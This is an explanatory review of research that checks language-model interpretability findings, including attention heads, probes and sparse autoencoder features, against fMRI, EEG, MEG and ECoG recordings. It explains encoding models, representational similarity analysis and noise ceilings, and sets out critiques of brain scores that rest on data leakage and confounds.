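# Which interpretability findings in language models have been checked against brain data

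## What is compared when a language model finding is checked against a brain?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Its findings in language models include a component that links a verb to its object, a direction in the model's internal space that separates cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, and early layers that carry parts of speech while later ones carry who did what to whom. Neuroscientists ask much the same questions about people, using recordings of the brain during reading or listening. Since about 2018, researchers have compared models with brains by giving a person and a model the same text and measuring how well the numbers inside the model account for the brain recording.

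Brain data can test an interpretability finding because they come from outside the model and do not depend on the method that produced the finding. The severity of the test depends on what is compared from the model and the brain.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that stack many layers of the same design. Most of them learn from a single task, next-word prediction. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product,

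P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

and training adjusts the model's weights so that real text gets a high probability. Nobody supplies labels for grammar or meaning. The same probabilities give each word a surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. BERT, an older model that turns up in many brain studies, learned from a variant of the task: it fills in hidden words and has access to the text on both sides of the gap.

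Inside the network every token has a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the standard BERT). Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own. With x for the vector and l for the layer,

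xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + attention output + feed-forward output.

Neuroscience papers usually call this vector the embedding or the hidden state. The vector is a sum, so at layer 8 it still contains most of what layers 1 to 7 added, which makes neighbouring layers hard to tell apart in a brain comparison.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens. For token i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every token j within its reach. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head outputs

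headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ Wᵥ Wₒ,

a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors after two learned matrices have transformed them. The weights themselves come from comparing a "query" vector for token i with a "key" vector for token j. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, use the phrase "hatch the secret plan" as an example. In a head that specialises in direct objects, "plan" puts a large weight on "hatch", and its vector picks up the information that somebody is hatching it. The standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and every head outputs 64 numbers. A researcher can therefore take several different things from one layer to a brain recording: the whole 768-number vector, the 64 numbers that one head has just contributed, or merely the size of that contribution.

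### What the findings are about

Some findings concern what information is present in a model, and researchers usually look for it with a probe. They collect the model's vectors for, say, positive and negative sentences, train a simple classifier to separate them, and measure its accuracy on new sentences. Probes have recovered parts of speech and whole parse trees from BERT. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading off what the model has computed, so some studies also train a probe on randomised labels for comparison. They also note that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation, since the model may carry the information without using it.

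Other findings name the units that carry the information. Sometimes the unit is an attention head: Elhage and colleagues identified "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it then. Single neurons make poor units, because most of them respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites each vector z as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

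z ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ, with most of the h equal to zero.

The dictionary may have 32,000 entries for a model with 2,304 numbers per vector. People then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and label it, for example, as "questions" or "scenery".

Findings about geometry describe how features are positioned relative to one another. The best-known example comes from word vectors from 2013, before transformers. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a point close to "Paris". The difference between a capital and its country behaves like one direction in the space, and much current work assumes that models encode most features as directions.

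To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation they overwrite a component's output, with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and see how much worse the model performs. In activation patching they copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another:

effect of c = difference between f(x) and f(x, with component c set to its value from the other run).

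If the copied activation flips the model's answer from "Italy" to "France", the answer depended on something the component carried. Interventions can also mislead, because setting a component's activation to zero can push later layers into states that never occur when the model runs normally, and later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its role.

### What the recordings can resolve

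Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, review the instruments, and the first four rows below follow their figures.

| Recording | Signal | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | blood oxygenation | millimetres | seconds |
| EEG | voltage at the scalp | centimetres | milliseconds |
| MEG | magnetic field outside the head | under a centimetre | milliseconds |
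| ECoG | voltage on the brain's surface | millimetres | under a millisecond |
| Single neurons | electrical spikes of individual cells | one cell | one spike |

Much of the work in this area uses fMRI, which covers the whole brain without surgery. It records a signal from each voxel, a cube typically one to three millimetres on a side. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives a density of roughly 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, so a two-millimetre voxel holds a few hundred thousand neurons. The blood response peaks some six to eight seconds after the neural activity, by which time a listener has heard perhaps twenty more words. A finding checked with fMRI is therefore compared with the pooled activity of many neurons over a stretch of speech. EEG and MEG can follow the brain's response to a single word as it unfolds, but they locate the source of that response poorly.

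ECoG does well on both counts, but it requires electrodes under the skull. The participants are therefore patients, usually with epilepsy or a tumour, and surgeons place the electrodes where they are needed for treatment. Recordings from single neurons are even rarer. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) recorded individual cells in the left prefrontal cortex of patients who listened to speech while awake during brain surgery. Of the methods in the table, this is the closest to the level of detail in interpretability research, where a researcher can inspect every unit, but the electrodes sample only a tiny patch of one region.

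### Encoding models

Most comparisons use an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recording from the model's activations. Let y be one voxel's responses to a series of sentences, and let X be a table with one row per sentence and one column per feature. The assumption is

y = Xw + noise,

where w holds one weight per feature. A transformer supplies hundreds or thousands of features and an experiment may have only a few hundred sentences, so ordinary regression would fit the noise. Ridge regression discourages this with a penalty on large weights. It picks the w that minimises

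‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², which gives w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The researcher chooses λ by testing many values on the training data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports a search from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴.

Take three sentences, one voxel and two features: the number of people a sentence mentions and the number of rare words in it. The sentences have the feature values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the voxel responds with 3, 1 and 4. With no penalty the regression finds w = (3, 1), a perfect fit of three units of response per person and one per rare word. With λ = 1,

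XᵀX + λI = [3 1; 1 3], Xᵀy = (7, 5), and so w = (2, 1).

The penalty has reduced the larger weight. The encoding model is then given three new sentences, with the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and predicts responses of 4, 2 and 3. If the voxel responds with 4, 3 and 2, the correlation between prediction and recording is r = 0.5. Real studies repeat this for every voxel, with far more data.

Whether 0.5 is good depends on how repeatable the voxel's responses are, and the noise ceiling estimates that. One common method needs several presentations of the same sentences. The researcher averages the responses in each half of the presentations, correlates the two halves and converts the result:

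noise ceiling = √(2r½ / (1 + r½)), where r½ is the correlation between the halves.

If the two halves of the data correlate at 0.47, the ceiling is 0.80. A score of 0.5 divided by that ceiling gives a normalised brain score of about 0.63. Normalising makes studies easier to compare, but it also carries any error in the ceiling into the result. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for the estimators in common use and found that the existing methods set the ceiling too low, each in different settings. A ceiling that is too low inflates the normalised score. If the true ceiling in this example were 0.90, the score would be 0.56.

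*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses a fairly typical design. Seven people listened to autobiographical radio stories in a scanner. The regression was trained on nine stories and tested on its predictions of responses to a tenth, in voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.4. Every feature entered the regression four times, at delays of about two to eight seconds, to allow for the slow blood response.

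A good score shows only that "some information" in the features is also represented in the brain activity, according to Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. It need not be the information the researcher had in mind. In an example from their tutorial, people watched silent film clips, and labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted responses in early visual areas, which have little to do with such categories. The labels happened to correlate with the amount of motion in the picture. Once motion was included in the same regression, the labels predicted responses only in areas known to respond to categories.

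Variance partitioning measures how much each predictor explains that the others don't. Suppose a set of model features alone explains 10% of a voxel's variance, surprisal alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 12%. The features then explain 12 − 8 = 4% that surprisal doesn't, surprisal explains 2% that the features don't, and the remaining 6% could be attributed to either. If a paper reported only the 10%, the reader couldn't tell how much of it surprisal could also explain.

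### Representational similarity analysis

Without fitting weights, representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether pairs of stimuli that produce similar responses in one system also do so in another. For each system, researchers compute the dissimilarity between its responses to the two stimuli in every pair, then correlate the two systems' lists of dissimilarities. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe this procedure and recommend a rank correlation, because distances between fMRI patterns may not grow in proportion to distances between the underlying neural patterns.

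Suppose a model represents sentences A, B and C as (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 1). The straight-line distances are 5 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 4.2 between B and C. A brain region with two voxels responds to the same sentences with (2, 2), (5, 6) and (2, 4), which gives distances of 5, 2 and 3.6. The three pairs rank in the same order by distance in the model and the region, so the rank correlation is 1. A second region responds with (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 3), which gives distances of 3, 2 and 3.6. B and C are now farther apart than A and B, so the rank correlation is only 0.5.

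Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require anyone to decide which voxel goes with which feature, the advantage that *Representational geometry* (2013) stresses. Its drawback is that every dimension counts according to its size, so a few large irrelevant dimensions can hide a real similarity. An encoding model can find a small brain-relevant part of a language model's vector and ignore the rest. The two methods can therefore give different results on the same data without either being wrong.

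Interpretability researchers also use both methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that RSA began as a tool for brain recordings and was later applied to artificial networks, and that a linear probe is essentially what brain imagers had long called multi-voxel pattern analysis.

### Three strengths of check

With these tools a study can establish quite different things, and it helps to have names for them.

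A predictive check shows that a model's activations predict the brain recording, or resemble it in representational similarity analysis (RSA). This means that the activations and the recording share some information about the text. It provides little evidence about any particular interpretability finding, because the activations contain everything the model has computed about the text, and a good score can arise in several ways without any shared computation.

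A specific check tests whether a structure found by interpretability research, such as a type of attention head or a set of SAE features, predicts brain activity better than matched alternatives do. The strength of the evidence depends on the alternatives chosen. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used SAE features in place of a model's ordinary vectors to predict fMRI responses to 200 sentences in eight people. The SAE features predicted the responses better than features from mismatched text everywhere, better than surprisal alone only in some groups of voxels, and about as well as the original vectors. The features can therefore serve as readable substitutes for the vectors, but these results don't show that the SAE's way of dividing up the vectors matches the brain better than other ways would.

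A causal check tests whether the model relies on the brain-like structure. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, scored every attention head in 17 models by how closely its outputs resembled human EEG during a pattern-completion task. They then removed the most brain-like heads and measured the models on the same task. Performance fell far less than when they removed the heads identified by patching. A predictive check would have shown that the brain-like heads resembled the EEG, but not that removing them had this smaller effect.

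Most published work makes only the predictive check. Pinier and colleagues write that researchers rarely examine whether brain-aligned units have a causal role in the model, and that earlier tests were indirect, such as training a model to be less brain-like and observing a drop in its performance. Zhang and colleagues treat predictive alignment as evidence of shared dimensions of representation, and ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before claiming a shared mechanism.

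Even a causal check tests causation only in the model. Researchers remove an attention head from the model, but they only record the brain's activity. The head may matter to the model and resemble a brain signal that plays no part in the person's understanding of the sentence.

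## What can produce a good brain score without shared computation?

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In one dataset, GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, explained all the variance that was not due to noise. Models that were better at next-word prediction tended to have higher brain scores. Untrained transformers, whose weights are random, also scored surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took GPT2-XL's score and the link with next-word prediction as evidence that prediction shapes language comprehension in the brain. They took the untrained models' scores as a sign that the transformer design itself favours brain-like computation. Several later studies reused these recordings and methods.

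A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has since reanalysed the same recordings in two papers, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The second includes more models. Both focus on the language network, the mostly left-hemisphere areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords.

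| Dataset | Participants | Task | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 10 | read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI, one value per voxel for each of 627 sentences |
| Fedorenko | 5 | read 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time | ECoG, 97 electrodes |
| Blank | 5 | listened to 8 stories | fMRI, 1,317 scans, 60 regions |

### Slow signals and shuffled splits

Researchers test an encoding model on recordings held out from training. A contiguous split holds out a block, such as a whole passage or story. A shuffled split picks the test items at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set.

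Shuffling would be harmless if successive recordings were independent of each other. In practice recordings close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. Suppose one voxel's signal wanders slowly while somebody reads four passages of three sentences each:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
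| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The regression gets four features, which only label the passage. Every sentence in B has the features (0, 1, 0, 0), whatever its words are. Now take a shuffled split that puts the middle sentence of each passage in the test set and trains on the other eight. With almost no penalty on the weights, the regression predicts each test sentence as the average of its two neighbours, which gives 1, 4, 7 and 4. The voxel's actual responses are 2, 3, 7 and 4, so the correlation is r = 0.94. The critical papers mostly use a different score,

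R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average),

and here it is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86.

A contiguous split holds out all of passage D instead. The label for D is zero in every training sentence, so its weight stays at zero and the regression predicts the training average, 4, for all three sentences. This constant prediction captures none of the change in the voxel's response from 5 to 4 to 3, and R² is exactly 0.

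Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline on this principle, called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It has one feature per time point, blurred so that neighbouring points in the same passage overlap and points in different passages do not. With shuffled splits, OASM outscored GPT2-XL in both experiments in the Pereira data. In the Blank stories, its R² was about 104 times as high as GPT2-XL's.

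A baseline can score as well as a language model and still explain different variance, so the group also measured the overlap:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the baseline) / (R² of the language model).

In the earlier variance-partitioning example, surprisal would account for 1 − 4/10 = 60% of what the model features explained. By this measure, Hadidi and colleagues found that OASM accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira, over half on Fedorenko and nearly all on Blank. They add that some of this variance probably comes from language, because sentences in one passage also resemble each other in content. Shuffled splits make it impossible to tell how much.

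The leak changes which layers appear most brain-like as well as how high they score. In the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. The layer-by-layer scores from the two splits correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the tokens of a sentence. In the ECoG data, the two sets of scores agreed moderately well, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61.

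Shuffled splits are concentrated in one line of work. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used them, only one of which said so clearly. Among 28 encoding studies that used other datasets, they found only one with shuffled splits.

### Position, length and untrained models

Strict splits remove the leak but leave simpler confounds. If the brain's response rises over the course of every sentence, any feature that tracks word position will predict it in new sentences too. Features that track the number of words in a sentence, or in the stretch of speech before a scan, can also predict the response without shared computation.

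These two quantities explain why untrained models score well. Feghhi and colleagues traced how random weights can carry information about them. GPT2-XL adds a vector for each token position to its input. Even when those vectors are random, sentences at the same place in a passage have similar totals when their token vectors are summed. The information about length comes from the first feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a small positive average. These small amounts accumulate when the token vectors are summed, so longer sentences get larger totals.

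In the two Pereira experiments, sentence position and length accounted for 98.4% and 100% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. Hadidi and colleagues then found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% in all three datasets. The untrained model added nothing significant to these features in any voxel, electrode or region. In these recordings, that removes the main support for the idea that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

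Word position alone also accounted for about 82% of what trained GPT2-XL explained in the ECoG data. This result is harder to interpret, because the neuroscientists who made the recordings had already noticed that activity in many electrodes rises from word to word, and they linked the rise to building sentence meaning. The part of the score that position explains may therefore reflect a real response to language, but it isn't evidence for anything more specific than position.

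### Word meaning without context

GPT2-XL's vectors also capture the meanings of individual words, as do much older methods such as static word vectors. A static vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so "mouse" gets one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues added features to their baseline in order of complexity and measured how much of trained GPT2-XL's score the baseline accounted for at each step.

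| Features in the baseline | Pereira, first experiment | Pereira, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| + static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| + separate vectors for word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The last row uses the average of GPT2-XL's vectors for 100 sentences with the same grammatical structure as the original but different content words. Averaging removes most of the meaning and keeps the structure. Context and grammar add little once the simpler features are in the regression, and GPT2-XL on its own explained only about 3.4% of the variance in these voxels.

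Hadidi and colleagues reached a similar figure with GloVe, a set of static word vectors from 2014. Together with position and word rate, GloVe accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira, and adding GPT2-XL to this baseline improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. Results for three other language models were much the same. Position and word rate also accounted for over 80% of what their sentence-structure features explained, and for about 55% of what GloVe explained. Several studies have used the Pereira data to separate grammar from word meaning, but Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the data are poorly suited to this. The role of word meaning may not be specific to English. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports reliable brain scores in Mandarin, English and French, but concludes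 that they are less informative about shared computation than researchers had thought.

A large overlap means that we can't use these recordings to determine whether the brain uses static vectors or builds richer representations. But under contiguous splits, every language model in the comparison still outscored the static vectors on all three datasets. On the Blank stories, though, position and word rate outscored every language model.

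### Flexible regressions and free choices

One layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 features, while the two Pereira experiments have 384 and 243 sentences. Ridge penalties and tests on new data limit overfitting, but a large feature set still has an advantage because some combination of its features is likely to track time, position or length.

Researchers commonly score every layer of a model and report the best one, which gives models with many layers another advantage. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and if researchers choose the best one using the test data, some of its lead is luck. Hadidi and colleagues kept this practice for comparison with the 2021 study, but they also tested 48 versions of OASM, each with a different amount of blurring. Choosing on separate validation data gave nearly identical results.

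How a researcher turns token vectors into a sentence vector matters more. A common method takes the vector of the last token, usually a full stop. With this method, on Pereira with contiguous splits, models that process text from left to right significantly outperformed models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides, in 51.1% of comparisons. With averaging or summing of the token vectors, the figure fell below 10%.

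These choices affected the best-known finding of the 2021 study. Using contiguous splits and the best token method for each model, Hadidi and colleagues found no significant correlation between next-word prediction ability and brain score among the language models in any of the three datasets. A correlation appeared only when they included the static vectors, which are poor at both. They limit this conclusion to the three datasets. Studies with longer stories and more data often do find the correlation, and small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage because their many weights are harder to estimate. Even a solid correlation would leave open whether the brain predicts words or whether good predictors merely discover more features that are useful for describing language.

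### Comparing models with deliberately broken features

A more demanding approach compares the language model with altered versions of itself. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used three datasets of people listening to speech or watching films: Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG, recorded from inside the skull, and MEG-MASC, recorded with MEG. Some controls used random features, either the same number of them or ones with the same smoothness in time. Others used model features shifted along the recording, or models with the context reset at every sentence, the word order shuffled or the layer labels swapped. A combination of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity passed only if it beat both a baseline of simple stimulus properties and the strongest of these controls.

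None of the 146 combinations in the final table passed even this first stage. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data did pass, so the procedure could produce a positive result. But 134 of the 146 combinations came from MEG-MASC, so the finding is mainly about one dataset.

A month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested 144 combinations from each dataset, using eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The results were better this time, with 67 of 432 combinations passing the predictive test: 38 in Brain Treebank, 29 in Podcast ECoG and again none in MEG-MASC. Passing combinations came from all eight models and from early, middle and final layers, so success was not confined to any particular part of a model.

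The 67 passes and the failures are both weak evidence about the models. Averaged over participants, the raw correlations between prediction and recording were 0.0058, 0.0033 and −0.0001, with uncertainty ranges that all include zero, so there was hardly any predictive success for the controls to explain. Requiring a model to beat its strongest control is also a strict test. The highest of nine equally noisy, independent scores is on average about one and a half standard deviations above their mean, so a model that is only as good as its controls will usually lose. But the strictness of the test does not fully explain the failures, because when Jia compared the models with five types of control one at a time, the models' average advantage was zero or negative for four of the types.

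Jia removed quantities such as surprisal or clause boundaries from the model features and refitted the regression. The brain score dropped in 2,704 of 3,348 comparisons, but the drops were not specific enough to the removed quantity to meet the study's criterion. A drop in brain score after removing a feature is therefore poor evidence that the brain represents that feature, unless removing a comparable feature lowers the score less.

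### Replies and results under strict splits

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested several of these concerns using fMRI data from six people who read 243 of the Pereira sentences. Nineteen transformers trained on text predicted the responses, and OPT-2.7B, a left-to-right model, scored highest at 0.65. Three transformers trained on proteins, with a similar design and the same fill-in-the-gap task as BERT, showed no alignment. The scores held up when Parra compressed the brain data to 50 dimensions. Two further measures, which compare distances between sentences instead of fitting a regression, also supported the match.

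The protein models show that a transformer of the right size and design is not enough to produce a good brain score. They are weaker evidence against leakage between training and test sentences. Leakage helps any model that represents neighbouring sentences as similar. A text-trained model does this because the sentences share a topic, but a protein model has no reason to. Parra used five-fold cross-validation on sentences that come in passages of three or four, so leakage could have raised the scores unless each fold held out whole passages. The compression test is also incomplete, because it reduced the number of dimensions in the brain data and not in the model features, which are what could make the regression too flexible.

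Parra also found that removing the models' position information lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, and interpreted this as a loss of sentence structure. Sentence length could also explain the drop, since the average of a sentence's position vectors depends on how many words the sentence has. Zeroing the position signal may also have put the models in an abnormal state, which is a common risk with ablations.

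Changing the similarity measure also does not remove confounds from the stimuli. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* showed in simulations with images that two systems can classify objects in qualitatively different ways and still get a high score from representational similarity analysis (RSA) if the images contain suitable confounds.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) make a better case that confounds don't fully explain brain scores. They compared models of eight sizes, at 34 points in training, with five sets of brain recordings. Brain scores tracked the models' command of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. For one model, Pythia-410M, they report scores on a story held out from the regression, which rules out leakage between neighbouring sentences. Sentence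 length and position are also unlikely to explain a rise in scores over training, because models with random weights already convey them. Static word meaning could explain part of the rise, since models learn it from text. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute untrained models' scores to the way those models integrate context, but Hadidi and colleagues needed only position and word rate to explain such scores.

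The method in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) deals with word meaning by subtraction. The researchers gave a model normal text and then the same words in scrambled order, and compared the brain scores. The difference can be written as

change = change from word meaning + change from next-word prediction + change from anything else,

and the first term is zero because both versions contain the same words. With further contrasts to separate the other two, they concluded that neither word meaning nor next-word prediction fully explains the match. This design is especially useful for interpretability findings about context or grammar, because the control differs from the real text in little else.

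### Equal scores, different organisation

A model can also pass every control for leakage and confounds and still get a good score while computing something different from what the brain computes. The clearest demonstration is a study of vision rather than language, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026). It compared 47 image and video models with fMRI from ten people who watched three-second clips. Models with different designs and training tasks got practically equivalent scores for most visual areas. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

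Höfling and colleagues then asked for more than a high score in one area. They took a brain area in one person and measured how well it matched every visual area in another person, which gives a profile:

profile = (match with area 1, match with area 2, …, match with area N).

These profiles were stable across people and distinct for each area. A model layer that really resembles V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should match V1 well and later areas less well, as V1 itself does. The researchers computed the same kind of profile for each model layer and correlated it with the brain's. No model's profiles matched the brain's as closely as two brains' profiles matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores, but their profiles matched the brain's poorly for most areas.

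Jia's June study ran a related test on language, comparing the pattern of a model's prediction accuracy across electrodes or sensors with the corresponding pattern in the brain data. In Brain Treebank, the average similarity was 0.10 for the real models and 0.38 for the strongest controls, which also scored higher than the real models in the other two datasets. Because these language models predicted so little brain activity, the vision result is more informative. It is still unknown whether language models that predict brain activity well would pass such a test.

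### A checklist of controls

A reported match between a particular structure in a model and the brain deserves more trust the more of these steps the researchers took:

- They held out whole passages or stories, and chose the layer and the regression penalty without using the test data.
- They put position, sentence length and word rate into the regression, along with the sound of the speech if people were listening.
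- They added static word vectors before crediting context or grammar.
- They ran the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, and on random features of the same number and smoothness.
- They compared the structure with close alternatives from the same model, such as other attention heads or an equally large set of other features.
- They showed that the result holds across participants and across reasonable ways of combining tokens.
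- Where they found no match, they showed that the same data and method could detect a signal known to be there.

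## Do brains and language models both predict upcoming words?

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly guesses its next input and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. Language models train in roughly this way, so when their activations matched brain recordings, several groups took the match as evidence that people also understand language by predicting it. That conclusion combines three claims, and each could be true without the other two:

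- The brain's response to a word depends on the word's surprisal.
- The brain represents a word before the person hears or reads it.
- The brain's representations of language resemble a model's because prediction shaped both.

Only the first claim has held up well. The main evidence for the second, from people listening to natural speech, has a simpler explanation. The third may be true, but brain scores provide little support for it.

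### Responses to surprising words

The oldest evidence comes from the N400, a negative dip in the EEG that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. In 1980 Kutas and Hillyard found that the dip is deeper when a word makes no sense in its sentence, and later studies found the same for words that make sense but are unexpected. Researchers used to measure how expected a word was by asking people to complete the sentence, which is impractical for a whole book. With a language model, they can calculate the surprisal of every word in any text, which measures how unexpected the word is. Early studies used n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from the few words before it. The review by Zhang and colleagues reports that surprisal from even these simple models reliably predicts brain responses to language, including the N400.

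Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022), in *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, tested whether predictability affects the brain's response to every word or only to words that the context makes highly predictable. They calculated surprisal with GPT-2 and used two sets of recordings from people listening to audiobooks: an hour of EEG from 19 people and nine hours of MEG from three. They then compared three regressions.

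- The baseline had no measure of predictability. It did include word frequency, the sound of the speech and an estimate of how hard the word's meaning is to fit into the context.
- The occasional-guessing regression added 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, but only for words in the most constraining contexts.
- The continuous-prediction regression added the surprisal, −log p, for every word.

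The term 1 − p is the average error of a listener who commits to a single guess and guesses the upcoming word with probability p. This error rises linearly as p falls, whereas surprisal rises by one bit each time p halves. The difference matters for rare words. Surprisal rises by one bit both when p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and when it falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but 1 − p rises by 0.25 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second.

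Continuous prediction fitted the recordings best. In the EEG group, its average advantage was about 0.7 standard deviations over occasional guessing (t = 3.18) and about 1.1 over the baseline (t = 5.01). It also fitted best in each of the three MEG participants. Using the logarithm and including every word, even function words such as "the", both improved the fit. The effect on the EEG peaked at 400 milliseconds and closely resembled an N400.

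Heilbron and colleagues also split GPT-2's prediction into parts to measure how surprising each word was in its grammar, meaning and sounds. They tagged the part of speech of each possible next word, averaged the candidates' GloVe vectors to get an expected meaning, and broke the candidates into speech sounds. In the MEG data, each kind of surprise explained some variance that the others did not, in partly different brain areas, although the result for sounds was only marginal in one participant.

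Studies using fMRI and ECoG also link brain activity to surprisal. In *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, an fMRI study of 27 people who heard a 12-minute story, GPT-2's surprisal explained activity in both temporal lobes and the left prefrontal cortex. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded ECoG from nine epilepsy patients. Activity followed surprisal most closely about 400 milliseconds after a word began, even after they controlled for the uncertainty of GPT-2's prediction before the word. Researchers therefore need to control for surprisal when they test a more detailed model feature. Lepori and colleagues found frontal regions where surprisal alone was enough to explain the activity.

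These findings could arise without the brain predicting words in advance. An improbable word is usually also harder to fit into the sentence after it appears, and linguists first proposed surprisal as a measure of that difficulty. Heilbron and colleagues partly controlled for this difficulty by including an estimate of it in their baseline, but an imperfect estimate leaves some of it uncontrolled. The N400 also reflects more than prediction error. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, a study of EEG and MEG recordings from 29 German listeners, stresses that highly predictable words also produce activity in the N400 range, as part of the normal process of combining words into a meaning.

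The model that predicts text best may not give the best estimate of how much a word surprises a human reader. AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated the loss of Pythia models on each word, which is the same as its surprisal, with the time that 180 people spent reading it. Early in training, the match with reading times improved as the models got better at prediction. Later it got worse, as the models became better than people at predicting text. A current model may therefore give a high probability to a word that a human reader does not expect.

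### Signals before a word begins

Goldstein and colleagues looked for direct evidence of prediction in patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people went through the transcript and tried to guess each of its 5,113 words from the previous ten. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to assign higher probabilities to the words that people guessed more often (r = 0.79). People can evidently predict a good deal of ordinary speech when asked, but the patients were not asked to predict anything.

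For each electrode, the researchers fitted a separate regression at every time lag around the start of a word to predict the electrode's activity from the word's static GloVe vector. In the 160 electrodes that passed a first test, the predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, and were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it began.

Neighbouring words are related, so brain activity that seems to predict the next word might only reflect the previous one. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with several controls. They replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones that only identify the word, dropped word pairs that occurred more than once, and removed the previous word's information from each vector. The signal before the word remained each time. They also examined words that GPT-2 had predicted wrongly. For example, after "our story begins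 deep in the", GPT-2 predicted "ocean" but the speaker said "rainforest". In such cases, brain activity before the word matched the vector of GPT-2's prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word the patient heard.

With GPT-2's vectors instead of GloVe's, the signal began as early as four seconds before the word. This longer lead is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because a GPT-2 vector also contains information about the preceding words, which the patients had already heard. A decoder also identified words from brain activity more accurately with GPT-2's vectors. At 150 milliseconds after the word began, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 with GPT-2 and 0.68 with GloVe, where 0.5 is chance.

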